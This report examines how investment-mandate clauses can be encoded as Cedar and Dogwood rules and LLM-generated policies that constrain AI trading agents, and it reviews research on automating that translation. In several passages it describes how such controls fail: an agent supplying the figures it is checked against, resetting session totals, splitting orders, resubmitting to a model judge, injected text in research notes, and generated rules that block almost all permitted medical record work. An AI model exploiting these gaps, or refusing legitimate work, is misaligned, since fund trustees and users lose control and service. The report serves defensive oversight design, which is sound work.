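| Action | What they want to do | Buy | Name of the tool |
| Resource | What they want to do it to | The gateway to the fund's trading tools | The gateway itself |
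| Context | The details | Issuer, size of the order | Arguments of the tool call |

The model cannot forge the login token, but it writes the arguments.

### Permit, forbid and automated analysis

Every Cedar rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. The engine denies any request that no permit covers, and one matching forbid overrides every permit. Rule order makes no difference, and the same request with the same data always gets the same answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) models the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and proves that default denial and the priority of forbid rules always hold. Work on the proofs also exposed several bugs in the design.

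A schema lists the possible actions and the data that comes with each. Cedar's validator checks the rules against the schema and rejects any that refer to a nonexistent field. A second tool translates the rules into formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a formula true. The solver compares two versions of a rule by searching for a request that one allows and the other blocks. This search covers every possible request, whereas a compliance analyst's trial trades cover only a few. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, builds on the database query language Datalog. It can express calculations that Cedar leaves out, such as adding up a list of holdings, but it has no equally complete translation for a solver.

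In an AWS example, a shop's agent may offer bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The comparison catches this by marking the new version as more permissive.

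Trustees could demand the same report before anyone changes the rules that encode their mandate. The report would show a limit moving from 5% to 6%, but it would miss a change like the new trading data at Woodford's firm, which would affect only the numbers fed into the rule and not its text.

### The 5% limit in Cedar

Take the earlier example of the 5% issuer limit, in which the $100 million fund holds $4.6 million of a company and the agent orders another $600,000. A Cedar rule for the clause could look like this:

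```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"portfolio-agent",
  action == Action::"buy",
  resource == Fund::"pension-fund"
)
when {
  context.orderValue > 0 &&
  100 * (context.issuerHolding + context.orderValue)
      <= 5 * context.fundValue
};
```

Cedar has no division, and it can compare decimals but not add or multiply them, so the rule multiplies both sides by 100. The left side is 100 × $5.2 million, or $520 million, and the right side is 5 × $100 million, or $500 million. The condition is false, so no permit applies and the engine denies the order. An order for $400,000 would pass, because it would bring the holding to exactly 5% and the clause allows "no more than 5%".

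Writing the limit as a forbid rule instead could let prohibited orders through, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) confirms. Many coders would write it that way because a forbid overrides every permit. But if the host system (the software that calls the engine) failed to send the fund's value, Cedar would ignore the forbid rule, and a general permission to buy would let the order through. An extremely large order would have the same effect. Cedar's whole numbers stop at about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, so a forbid rule that blocks the order for $600,000 would fail to block one for $100 quadrillion, because multiplying that amount by 100 causes an overflow.

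The permit rule fails safely in both cases, because the engine denies an order when no permit is satisfied. But somebody may later add a second permit, perhaps for rebalancing, and forget to repeat the limit. The safest encoding uses both rules and a schema that makes all three numbers mandatory. However, the validator won't catch the overflow, and using it is optional according to the Cedar documentation.

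### The numbers behind the rule

The host must calculate the values of the holding, the order and the fund and pass them to the engine. To value the holding, it must find all the company's shares and bonds in the portfolio, decide which subsidiaries to include and apply current prices. To value the order, it must multiply the quantity by a price that may change before the broker fills the order. To value the fund, it must add up the value of all the assets and subtract the debts.

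The proofs about Cedar do not extend to this work. Suppose $300,000 of the $4.6 million is in a subsidiary's bonds, and the host leaves them out and reports a holding of $4.3 million. The engine correctly calculates a total of $4.9 million, and the order passes. The result is as wrong as the one Western Asset's false label produced, and the log will show a successful check.

In AgentCore the problem is worse. According to AWS's page on schema constraints, the only context a rule can read is the tool call's arguments, so the model would supply all three numbers. If it gave the fund's value as $110 million, the limit would rise to $5.5 million and the order would pass. This could happen by mistake, for example if the model copied last month's figure from a report. A fund that runs Cedar inside its own trading system avoids the problem because the fund's code assembles the context.

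### What a check on single orders misses

Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, which limits rules about the order of actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes the language as "stateless by design".

Suppose the agent splits its purchase into two orders of $300,000 and sends them seconds apart. Each would bring the $4.6 million holding to $4.9 million, so each passes, but together they bring it to $5.2 million. The host can prevent this by adding each order to the holding as soon as it is accepted, before the broker fills it. The second check then starts from $4.9 million and fails.

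The same approach works for a turnover limit. If the mandate caps purchases at 50% of the fund a year, the host can keep a running total and send it with each order, and a Cedar rule can compare it with $50 million. For a required sign-off, the host could send a field showing whether a person has approved the order. It would first have to check that the approval covers this order, has not expired and has not been used for another trade. Each of these solutions moves part of the mandate out of the readable rule and into the host's code, which Cedar's analysis does not cover.

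The engine also doesn't detect passive breaches, because they involve no tool call. The 5% rule will block further purchases of the company, but the fund still needs a post-trade check and a person or program required to act on the result.

### Rules over time in Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 and built it into AgentCore. Any valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, but a Dogwood rule can add conditions about what the agent has already done. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine keeps a history of the agent's session and consults it for each new request. It can check whether something happened within a given period or whether a condition has held since some event, and it can calculate how many times something happened or the total of a series of amounts.

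The history contains three kinds of event. A request event records that the agent asked for something, a response event records that the tool completed it, and an error event records a denial or failure. Suppose the trustees want to limit the damage a malfunctioning agent can do, so they add this clause: "The manager shall buy no more than $400,000 of any one issuer in any 24 hours." The following encoding of the clause adapts templates for common rules from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*.

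```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Fund___buy",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
    (sum v for (v: Long), (k: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Fund___buy"::request{
          input.issuer: context.input.issuer,
          input.orderValue: v,
          eventResource: resource
        } && tp(k)
      )
    )) == spent && spent > 400000
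  )
};
```

The rule finds every request to buy the same issuer in the past 24 hours, including the order under review, and adds up their values in a total called "spent". The first order for $300,000 passes. The second brings the total to $600,000, so the engine blocks it. A separate rule should reject negative order values, because a "purchase" of minus $300,000 could lower the total and allow more buying.

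The word "request" in the rule is essential. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished yet, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. Counting requests is safer, but an order the broker never fills still uses up part of the day's allowance.

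AWS's documents are inconsistent about whether the engine records a request event for an order it has blocked. The documentation says that the engine records a request event for each "authorized request" and an error event for a denial. However, *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* treats request events as covering every attempt, including denied ones. Suppose an agent tries to buy $600,000 of an issuer's securities, is refused and then tries to buy $200,000. If blocked orders don't count, the second order passes. If they do, the total is $800,000 and the agent can't buy that issuer's securities until the first attempt is a day old. A firm should test whether blocked orders count before it relies on the rule.

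Dogwood can also reduce the danger of figures written by the model. AWS's templates include a rule that allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. A fund could require in the same way that the holding and the fund value in an order match what its accounting system returned within the past minute:

```
formerly within 1m
  AgentCore::Action::"Fund___get_exposure"::response{
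    input.issuer: context.input.issuer,
    output.issuerHolding: context.input.issuerHolding,
    output.fundValue: context.input.fundValue,
    eventResource: resource
  }
```

With this condition, a model that wrote $110 million instead of $100 million could not place the order. But the agent could use one lookup for two orders within the minute, so the accounting system must still include pending orders in the holding.

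### Where the history ends

Dogwood's history covers only one session, and whoever calls the gateway supplies the session's ID. A caller can reset the total to zero by starting a new session, so AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a "determined caller". The fund's own software should choose the ID, and the agent should have no way to change it.

Even then, a limit for the whole fund is hard to enforce. AgentCore combines the session ID with the user's identity, so two agents working for different users have separate histories even if they share an ID, and each could buy $400,000 of the same company. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) recommends narrow sessions because the engine processes only one authorization at a time in each. Orders would therefore queue in a session that covered a whole day's trading, but a narrower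 session keeps less history.

Dogwood's time windows are also limited to 24 hours, so they cannot cover a yearly turnover limit, and the host must still track that total. Dogwood cannot identify weekends or public holidays either, which rules out a deadline such as the CFA Institute's two business days for bringing an asset class back into range. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add calendar-based windows and rules about what must eventually happen. Those rules could help with passive breaches, where the duty is to act rather than to refrain.

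Cedar's automated analysis also doesn't work on rules that depend on earlier actions. The solver can compare two versions of the 5% limit but not two versions of the $400,000 limit, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. It makes sense to write clauses in plain Cedar where possible and to use Dogwood only for those that depend on earlier actions.

### Seven rules for a private bank

AWS's main demonstration of Dogwood is close to an investment mandate. It describes a fictitious private bank whose agent looks up clients, checks prices and places trades. It lists seven rules from the bank's compliance team with code for each, but the printed code does not match most of the rules.

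| The compliance team's rule | What the printed code does |
|---|---|
| Load the client's profile and portfolio before any trade | Imposes this order on rebalancing, but not on single trades |
| Trade only in a portfolio that the client's profile lists | Compares profile IDs and never checks the portfolio |
| Use a price at most one minute old | Requires a price from the past 30 seconds, but for any security |
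| Trade at most $60,000 per session | Adds up a cost field on price lookups, not on trades |
| Get the adviser's approval for trades over $25,000 | Accepts the word "approved" in the input to an approval tool, which the agent may be able to write |
| Stop trading after 15 minutes without the adviser | Permits trading only after 15 minutes without the adviser |

The remaining rule bars the agent from buying a security and then selling it at a loss. The code roughly implements this rule, but the explanation beneath the code describes a sale followed by a purchase.

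The way the rules combine does more harm than any single mistake. All the restrictions on trades are permit rules, and according to AWS's documentation on *Understanding Cedar policies*, one matching permit is enough to allow a call if no forbid applies. This contradicts AWS's statement that a call proceeds "if all policies permit". If the adviser left 20 minutes ago and the agent orders $1 million of shares without approval, the last rule in the table permits the order when it should block it, and none of the others can stop it.

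Using forbid rules with exceptions would have avoided this. In its guide to translating prose into Dogwood, AWS correctly encodes a similar requirement by forbidding refunds over $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the past half hour. A single permit rule that joined all seven conditions would also be logically correct, but AgentCore allows only three temporal operators per rule.

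The demonstration is only a tutorial, and no client lost money through it, but its authors work on the product and wrote the requirements themselves, whereas a compliance analyst usually has to interpret somebody else's mandate. Most of the mistakes could be found by testing the code against the tables of expected decisions that follow each rule in the tutorial. For example, the engine is supposed to deny a trade 20 minutes after the adviser's last contact, but replaying that case would have shown that the engine allows it. A firm can run such cases before it gives the agent any money, because AgentCore has a log-only mode that records the decisions a rule would produce without enforcing them.

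### Trying to encode "liquid" and "prudent"

AWS offers a tool that uses a language model to draft Dogwood rules from prose. The company says that some sentences cannot be translated, such as those that say "recently" instead of giving a number of minutes. Another example is the instruction to act in the customer's "best financial interest", which names no action, field or person that a rule could test. AWS recommends putting such duties in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations instead.

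A coder could still write a rule that permits a purchase when `context.isPrudent` is true, and Cedar would accept it if the schema listed that field. But in AgentCore the model would have to set the field before every order, so it would be judging its own prudence, which the rule is supposed to test.

"The fund shall stay liquid" is easier because the trustees can replace it with the requirement proposed earlier that the manager be able to sell at least 30% of the fund within 20 business days. The host can calculate that figure for the portfolio before and after each order. A new difficulty is that the clause describes a state of the fund, while a policy engine can only allow or block actions.

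Suppose the fund could sell $32 million of its $100 million in time, counting cash. If the agent spends $3 million of cash on unlisted shares, the share falls to 29%, and the rule should block the purchase. If the fund instead pays $4 million in pensions from its cash, $28 million of the remaining $96 million is liquid, or 29.2%. Blocking that payment would be absurd, since paying pensions is the reason to stay liquid. The rule must therefore exempt payments, and the fund can fall below 30% without breaking it. Once it has, the agent may want to sell $500,000 of unlisted shares, which would raise the figure to 29.7%. A rule that blocked every order leaving the fund below 30% would block this repair too. The encoding needs a second condition:

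```
forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"buy", Action::"sell"],
  resource
)
when {
  100 * context.liquidAfter < 30 * context.fundValue &&
  context.liquidAfter < context.liquidBefore
};
```

For "prudently", the same pattern can enforce the tracking-error cap suggested for the Unilever mandate, since Cedar can compare decimals. The cap covers only part of prudence, so the trustees may also want a person to judge the largest orders.

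Dogwood can enforce that such a review took place, but the trustees have to decide which orders need one, who may give it and how long an approval lasts. AWS's example of a share sale requires an approval within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. It doesn't include the price, so a sale that someone approved at $50 a share could go ahead at $30. It also doesn't limit the approval to one use, so the agent could sell that number of shares repeatedly until the hour is up. Another of AWS's templates makes each approval good for one completed action, although a second order sent before the first completes could still go through on the same approval. If the trustees want two people to approve, AgentCore's counting rule won't guarantee it, because one person who approves twice counts as two.

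They must also decide what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer. Under default denial, an unanswered request is refused. That is cautious for a purchase but could be costly for a sale in a falling market, so the mandate should name a deputy who can approve sales when the reviewer is away.

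## Language models that translate policy text into Cedar and Rego

Writing every clause of a mandate as a Cedar rule by hand is slow, so several research groups have used language models to translate policies into rules. They have tested this on access rules, such as "Nurses may read prescriptions", and on company policies for AI agents, but not on investment mandates. A pipeline that handles access rules well may still fail on a mandate, because access rules mostly state who may do what to which record, while a mandate is full of percentages and asset categories.

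### A generator and two critics

Mondl and colleagues, at the company Sondera, built a pipeline that takes an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any policy documents, and produces Cedar rules. Ordinary software first derives the schema from the tool descriptions. The pipeline then repeats three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts the rules.
2. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, checks the draft for syntax errors, fields that the schema does not contain, contradictions and rules that have no effect. It sends errors back to the model up to three times.
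3. A "soft critic", made of two calls to the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the meaning of the rules with the policy and scores them against a rubric.

If the generator wrote 50% where a mandate specified 5%, the hard critic would accept the rule because 50 is a valid number. Only the soft critic could catch the error, and it is another language model that can also make mistakes.

Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which AI agents look up and add to electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they gave the pipeline one by Hong and colleagues, who had written 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. The code of Hong's medical-record server contained further restrictions that were not in the policy text, and Mondl's group had Claude Opus 4.7 copy those too. They then replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the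 Cedar rules would have blocked.

| Recorded runs | Broke one of the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by the Cedar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 23.0% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, with the hand-coded rules enforced | 0% | 55.7% |
| Tasks designed to provoke violations | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| The same, with the hand-coded rules enforced | 0% | 85.7% |

### What the medical rules blocked and allowed

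Mondl and colleagues attribute the higher block rates to wider coverage of the policy. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules, and the figures suggest that it could do very little. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to add something to a record, almost the same result as banning all additions. That count includes a further set of runs in which agents used cruder tools. In the first row of the table, the rules also blocked 94 of the 216 runs in which the agent only looked things up.

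The most common reason for refusal was a missing confirmation. The policy requires the agent to repeat the patient's identity and the user to approve before anything goes into the record. The two rules that encode this requirement fired 416 times each. These refusals may be faithful to the policy. A live agent could have responded by asking for approval, but replaying old recordings cannot show whether it would have.

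Other refusals are harder to defend. One rule copied from the server blocks any order for a test or procedure whose stated priority is not "stat", the medical term for urgent. Another, taken from the policy, blocks urgent orders unless the user asked for urgency. Together they block every routine order that states a priority. A check for contradictions would not catch this, because both rules allow an urgent order when the user asked for urgency. Comments in the published code mention an earlier rule that blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for urgency, which the policy allows.

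Some rules are stricter than the text because an exception was hard to code. The policy tells the agent to confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended, but the rule forbids all duplicates. In another case the coder had to invent a number, so "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once. Someone coding an investment mandate might similarly turn "no undue concentration" into a 20% limit.

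The rules also leave gaps. The agent may read patient data only for "patient care", but the agent itself fills in the purpose, so it could write those words while compiling a marketing list. The check that the user has reviewed a patient's allergies searches the user's messages for words such as "checked" or "none", but a user might type "none" in answer to something else. Thirteen rules use session data, but only two block a call when that data is missing. The other 11 do nothing, and a general permission lets the call through.

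Mondl and colleagues do not report how many of the 88 rules they encoded. The published code cites 17 of the policy's 56 bullet points and has no rules for four of its eight sections. Those four cover matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, and are the medical equivalent of an investment mandate's instruction to "act prudently".

### Compiling, passing tests and being faithful

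Other researchers have scored the generated rules themselves. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model split each sentence into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, then write a Rego rule from those parts. Their September paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), compared a later version of P2P with a single direct prompt. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) had a model define what the rules must allow and forbid before it wrote them in Cedar. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had a model fill in a fixed form, which ordinary software then converted into rules for NGAC, an American government standard for access control.

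| Study | Sample | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, March | 485 statements, of which the system accepted 389 | The rule compiles; separately, it passes generated tests | 371 compiled; 305 of these passed the test with a permitted request and 367 the test with a forbidden one |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, September | 372 statements from the same dataset | The rule compiles and passes a style check and both tests | 50.3%, against 15.3% for a direct prompt |
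| Vatsa and colleagues | 200 requirements with reference rules | The rules permit exactly the same requests as the reference | 89.0%, against 66.0% for a direct prompt |
| Habib and colleagues | 714 sentences | Every rule states what its sentence states | 95.7%, against 83.9% to 90.3% for four alternatives |

The percentages cannot be compared because each study counts something different. A rule compiles if the policy engine can run it. It passes its tests if it gives the expected answers to a few sample requests. Neither result shows that the rule matches what the policy's writers meant.

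The earlier clause that caps real estate investment trusts (REITs) at 25% shows how a rule can meet the first two standards and fail the third. The example fund met that cap when measured against its total assets, but not against its shares. Suppose the client meant 25% of assets, but a model takes the clause to mean 25% of shares. The model writes a rule that blocks this portfolio, and the rule compiles. The same model then writes a test that expects a block, and the rule passes. The test shows only that the code matches the model's incorrect reading of the clause.

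Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk of "correlated errors" and plan to have a different model or a person write the tests. In the September version, however, the tests depend even more on the rule. Before running a test with a permitted request, the software adds any conditions from the generated rule that the test lacks. If a rule wrongly required every share to be listed in New York, the software would write "New York" into the sample order, and the test would pass. Among rules that compiled, the pass rate on this test rose from 82% in March to about 95% in September. Part of the rise may come from fitting the tests to the rules, though the pipeline had also improved in other ways.

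The tests with forbidden requests are also weak evidence. These Rego rules deny by default, so a rule that never allows anything passes every such test. The March result of 367 passes out of 371 is therefore less convincing than it appears.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list four errors that compile without a warning. A model may drop a qualifier such as "for their team". It may turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It may leave out the default denial, so that a request matching no rule gets no clear answer. Or it may express a prohibition only as the absence of a permission, which works until somebody adds another rule that grants the same access. For the eight prohibitions that both methods attempted, direct prompting produced an explicit prohibition in three cases and the pipeline in seven.

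The gap between the pipeline's 50.3% and the direct prompt's 15.3% mostly reflects the direct prompt's failure to return any code for 295 of the 372 statements, each of which counted as a failure. On the 77 statements for which both methods produced code, the pipeline met all the criteria for 90.9% and the direct prompt for 74.0%.

### Agreeing on the target first

Before AutoCedar writes any policy, it sets out the model's reading of the text as a target made up of floors and ceilings. A floor describes requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling sets the outer limit of what it may allow. For the 5% issuer limit, a floor would contain every purchase that leaves the holding at or below 5%, and a ceiling would exclude every purchase that takes it higher. A reviewer approves the target in small pieces, each linked to the sentence it came from. If the text does not make clear whether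 a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks, which is useful when a mandate permits "government bonds and listed shares" without ruling anything out.

Cedar's solver then searches for any request on which the draft policy and the target disagree. When the target is supplied, models now reliably write policies that match it. In a separate benchmark, two models produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks, at an average cost of less than five cents per task.

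In the 200-case test, AutoCedar completed 197 policies. All 197 passed an exhaustive check against their own targets, but only 178 matched the independent reference. The other 19 were wrong because their targets misdescribed what the writers wanted. In 16 of them, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a mandate.

Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, who might have caught some of these targets. But real mandates would probably produce more of them. A model wrote the 200 requirements by turning structured specifications into prose, and the researchers say this prose is more explicit than real documents.

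### Translating the rule back into English

Habib and colleagues look for misreadings in the finished rules. The language model fills in a form with fields for who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition, and the software prevents it from writing anything that doesn't fit. When they removed that restriction, 4.5% of the outputs did not compile. Once the form is complete, a program uses a template to write each rule as a plain English sentence. In a separate call, a language model then checks whether the original policy sentence states that rule. The system refers any mismatch to a person.

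This back-translation gives the reviewer a sentence to read instead of code. For the REIT cap, the reviewer would see "REITs may make up at most 25% of the fund's shares" beside a clause that doesn't mention shares, and could ask the client how the cap should be measured.

The check referred 75 of the 714 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 that the system had got wrong. Eighteen of the errors were permissions or duties that the form recorded only as facts about what belongs to what. The check found 17 of those, mainly through simple pattern checks that run alongside the judge. It found only one of four rules that had lost a condition. A shortened rule still resembles its source, so a judge that tests only whether the sentence states the rule may well accept it. Also testing whether the rule includes everything in the sentence would work better for clauses with endings such as "at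 the time of purchase".

The judge was the same model that had filled in the form, so it could make the same misreading in both roles. Habib and colleagues repeated the check with a judge from another model family, which found 24 of the errors. Using both judges left four errors undetected instead of five. In this small sample, most of the missed errors were hard for both models, so adding a second judge helped little.

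The 95.7% figure also depends on how the outputs were graded. Habib and colleagues graded them themselves, with help from a language model, but without knowing which system had produced each one. They counted an output as faithful even if it had a minor problem, such as a name that was slightly too general. Without those outputs, the figure is 77.0%. Such a name might do little harm in a course-registration system, but in a mandate, permission to hold "bonds" is different from permission to hold "secured bonds".

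Exact match with one annotator's rules would have been too harsh a measure. The system scored 44.5% on it, mostly because people can write the same rule in several correct ways. A direct extractor that was told each rule's type scored slightly higher, at 44.7%, but was faithful on only 90.3% of sentences.

Habib and colleagues also loaded the compiled rules into NIST's reference software for the standard and sent it 390 access requests. All 390 answers matched those expected from the compiled rules, which shows that the software enforces the rules but not that the rules are right. The software cannot check conditions, so the basic export granted conditional permissions at all times. This gave more access than the policy did for 98 of 715 permissions. A stricter export leaves those permissions out, and another program must check them.

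A more basic limitation for investors is that the form has no field for quantities such as 5%, so it could not record the simplest clause in the example mandate.

A back-translation is useful only if it describes the rule accurately. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain policies fluently but do not reliably reason about their exact effect. When models rebuilt a policy from a description, the result was equivalent to the original 45.8% of the time for models without step-by-step reasoning and 93.7% of the time for reasoning models. The researchers then built a tool that derives its summary from a mathematical analysis of the policy and rejects a model's simplification if it differs too much. On the hardest task in their user study, which was reviewing a policy change, the tool raised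 people's accuracy from 39% to 93%. Trustees who have to approve an encoding would probably need similar help, because few of them read Cedar.

Amazon sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service uses language models to turn a policy into formal logic, with optional human guidance. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a study of AI agents in finance, this approach stores each formal rule with a plain-language version, which a reviewer can compare with the original policy.

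### Clauses that get lost along the way

The share of a policy's rules that can be tested varies widely between documents. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests, which extracts individual rules from a policy and then uses a language model to decide whether each has an objective pass-or-fail test. The model marked 85.7% of the rules from the American health privacy regulation HIPAA as testable, 75.0% from Microsoft's standard for responsible AI, 43.6% from the AI risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, and 33.3% from the examined articles of the EU AI Act. A mandate with detailed investment guidelines probably resembles HIPAA more than it does the AI Act, but a loose investment policy statement may not.

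Finding the right clause is also easier than capturing its content. On the same four documents, Policy-to-Tests found 55% to 76% of the passages that human annotators had marked. But when Datla and colleagues compared the details of the extracted rules with the annotators' versions, the average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in wording may explain some of the low scores, but Datla and colleagues also report dropped qualifiers, misread exceptions and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall". In a mandate, that confusion could turn a soft target into a hard constraint, or the reverse.

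Even incomplete rules can reduce violations. Datla and colleagues added three HIPAA rules to an assistant and tested it on 60 prompts, two-thirds of them disguised or built from several parts to provoke a violation. The share of answers that broke a rule, as judged by a language model, fell from 34% to 5%.

Another approach attaches a policy's conditions to the tools they concern. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) compile company policy into guard code that runs before each tool call. They tried the method on an airline's customer-service policy and call the results encouraging but preliminary. For an investment mandate, a guard on the "buy" tool could check the issuer limit and the list of forbidden companies before every order.

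A guard on one tool cannot make an agent take a step that it has skipped. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by turning a policy into a workflow graph. A separate program tracks each request's progress and guides the agent through the required steps. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts by an average of 20 percentage points. For a mandate, such a graph could require a liquidity calculation before an order for unlisted shares, and a report to the trustees afterwards.

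Translating a policy sentence by sentence can also lose the connections between rules. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. The two $300,000 orders that together exceeded the 5% limit would fit one of its four categories, the cumulative sum violation. A test suite with one test per sentence would miss this problem, so a firm should also replay whole days of trading.

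### A model that judges each action

A firm could skip translating "prudent" and "suitable" and instead ask a language model to judge each order against the mandate's text. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested this approach on a human-resources assistant and an assistant for a security operations centre. A model first extracted rules from the design documents, and software turned them into a prompt with examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests. After security engineers reviewed the prompt, a second model used it to decide whether each input and output was within the assistant's permitted scope.

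The main attraction of a model judge is flexibility, because it can read the whole conversation and the reasons for an order. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also has a model check each tool call against the policy and the conversation. It points out that formal rules based on keyword lists fail when somebody phrases the same thing differently. The medical rule that searches for "none" has this weakness.

But Kholkar and Ahuja's judge made many mistakes. In tests with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each assistant, it classified 68% to 73% of the cases correctly with GPT-4o and 32% to 42% with Gemma 1B, a much smaller model. Extracting the rules was harder still. The best model, o1, extracted 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human-resources assistant and 19% of those for the security assistant. A judge cannot apply a rule that is missing from its prompt. These models are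 old, and current ones would probably do better. An investor could also avoid the extraction step by giving the judge the mandate itself.

Kholkar and Ahuja argue that such a judge is still useful as a first line of defence, with people reviewing unclear cases. Whether that holds for trading depends on which kind of mistake the judge makes, and an accuracy figure doesn't show this. If ten orders in a hundred break the mandate, a judge that approves every order is 90% accurate but catches no violations. An investor needs both the share of forbidden orders that the judge approves and the share of permitted orders that it blocks.

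Inconsistent judgments create another problem because an agent can resubmit a refused order. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a certain imprudent order 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that submits the order up to ten times, perhaps with a new justification each time, has a 65% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Resubmitting an order does not help against a Cedar rule. The firm can reduce this risk by making a refusal binding for a set period and having the software recognise a resubmitted order by its security and size instead of the agent's description. A majority vote among several calls also reduces random errors, but doesn't help if the model consistently misreads the clause.

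The judge also reads text that the agent or an outsider wrote. A research note could contain an instruction to approve the trade, or a persuasive but false claim. A policy engine ignores such text because it reads only the fields its rules name.

The same weaknesses do less harm when a model judges a translation, as Mondl's soft critic does, than when it judges orders at run time. The critic checks the rules before the agent trades, so a person has time to review its work. A run-time judge has to decide on each order while the market moves, and any of those decisions can be wrong.

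A floor and a ceiling could limit how much depends on the model's judgment. Trustees who cannot agree on a single number for "undue concentration" may still agree that 10% of the fund in one industry is fine and 35% is too much. Cedar rules could then allow orders that keep the industry at or below 10% and block purchases that take it above 35%. The model would judge only the orders in between, and a person would confirm its approvals above, say, 25%. The software would record each decision and the reasons given. If the trustees found after six months that they agreed with every approval below 18%, they could raise the floor to 18% so that the model had fewer orders to judge.

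## Language models that translate financial rules into code: Compliance-to-Code

Cedar needs other software for calculations such as adding up holdings. A general programming language such as Python can do the calculation and apply the limit in one program, so researchers have tested whether language models can turn financial rules directly into Python.

### How Compliance-to-Code breaks up a provision

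*Compliance-to-Code* (2025) is a dataset of Chinese financial rules, with texts from the Beijing Stock Exchange. It divides 361 regulations in ten categories into 1,159 units. Each unit has four parts: a subject, a condition, a constraint and any contextual information needed to apply them.

The same division works for a mandate. Here is an invented clause: "If market movements push a holding above 5% of the fund, the manager shall bring it back to 5% or less within ten business days on the London calendar. Days on which trading in the security is suspended do not count." The first sentence divides as follows.

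| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The manager |
| Condition | Market movements push a holding above 5% |
| Constraint | Bring it back to 5% or less within ten business days |
| Context | Business days follow the London calendar |

The second sentence would be a separate unit because it changes how to count the days in the first. Regulations contain many such connections, often between provisions many pages apart, so the dataset also records four types of relation between units.

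The dataset includes 307 programming tasks, each with Python code, the reasoning behind it and unit tests, which check a program against cases with known answers. When models worked from the original text, about 53% of their first attempts passed. Using the four-part structure raised that to about 61%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to about 78%. At that rate, a model's first attempts at coding a mandate with 40 codable limits would get about nine of them wrong.

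Models might do worse on real mandates, because Compliance-to-Code leaves out very ambiguous rules. The rules also have to be put into a structured form. FinCheck, the study's own pipeline, does this before it generates code and a final compliance report, so a condition lost in this step will also be missing from the code.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

Suppose a model wrote this program for the example clause:

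```
def complies(holding, today):                    # line 1
    if holding.weight <= 5:                      # line 2
        return True                              # line 3
    days = (today - holding.above_since).days    # line 4
    return days <= 10                            # line 5
```

Line 1 takes a holding and today's date. Lines 2 and 3 correctly accept any holding of 5% or less. For a larger holding, line 4 counts the days since it rose above 5%, and line 5 accepts it if the count is ten or lower.

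But line 4 counts calendar days. Ten business days usually take two weeks, so the program reports a breach several days early. It also counts days when nobody could trade the security. Both mistakes are annoying but fairly safe, because they make the program too strict.

The dangerous mistake is that the program doesn't check whether market movements caused the excess. If an AI agent buys shares until a holding reaches 6%, the program treats the purchase as a passive breach and allows ten days to correct it, even though the mandate prohibits the purchase.

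Two obvious unit tests would miss all of this, because the program correctly passes a holding that drifted to 6% three days ago and fails one that drifted there 30 days ago. A third test, in which the manager raised the holding to 6% by buying more yesterday, would expose the missing condition. The four-part structure helps because a reviewer can look for the line of code that implements each part.

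### What newer systems have achieved

A 2026 model would probably improve on the 78%, since models have become much better at programming. Later studies do not show by how much, because they used different rules and different scores.

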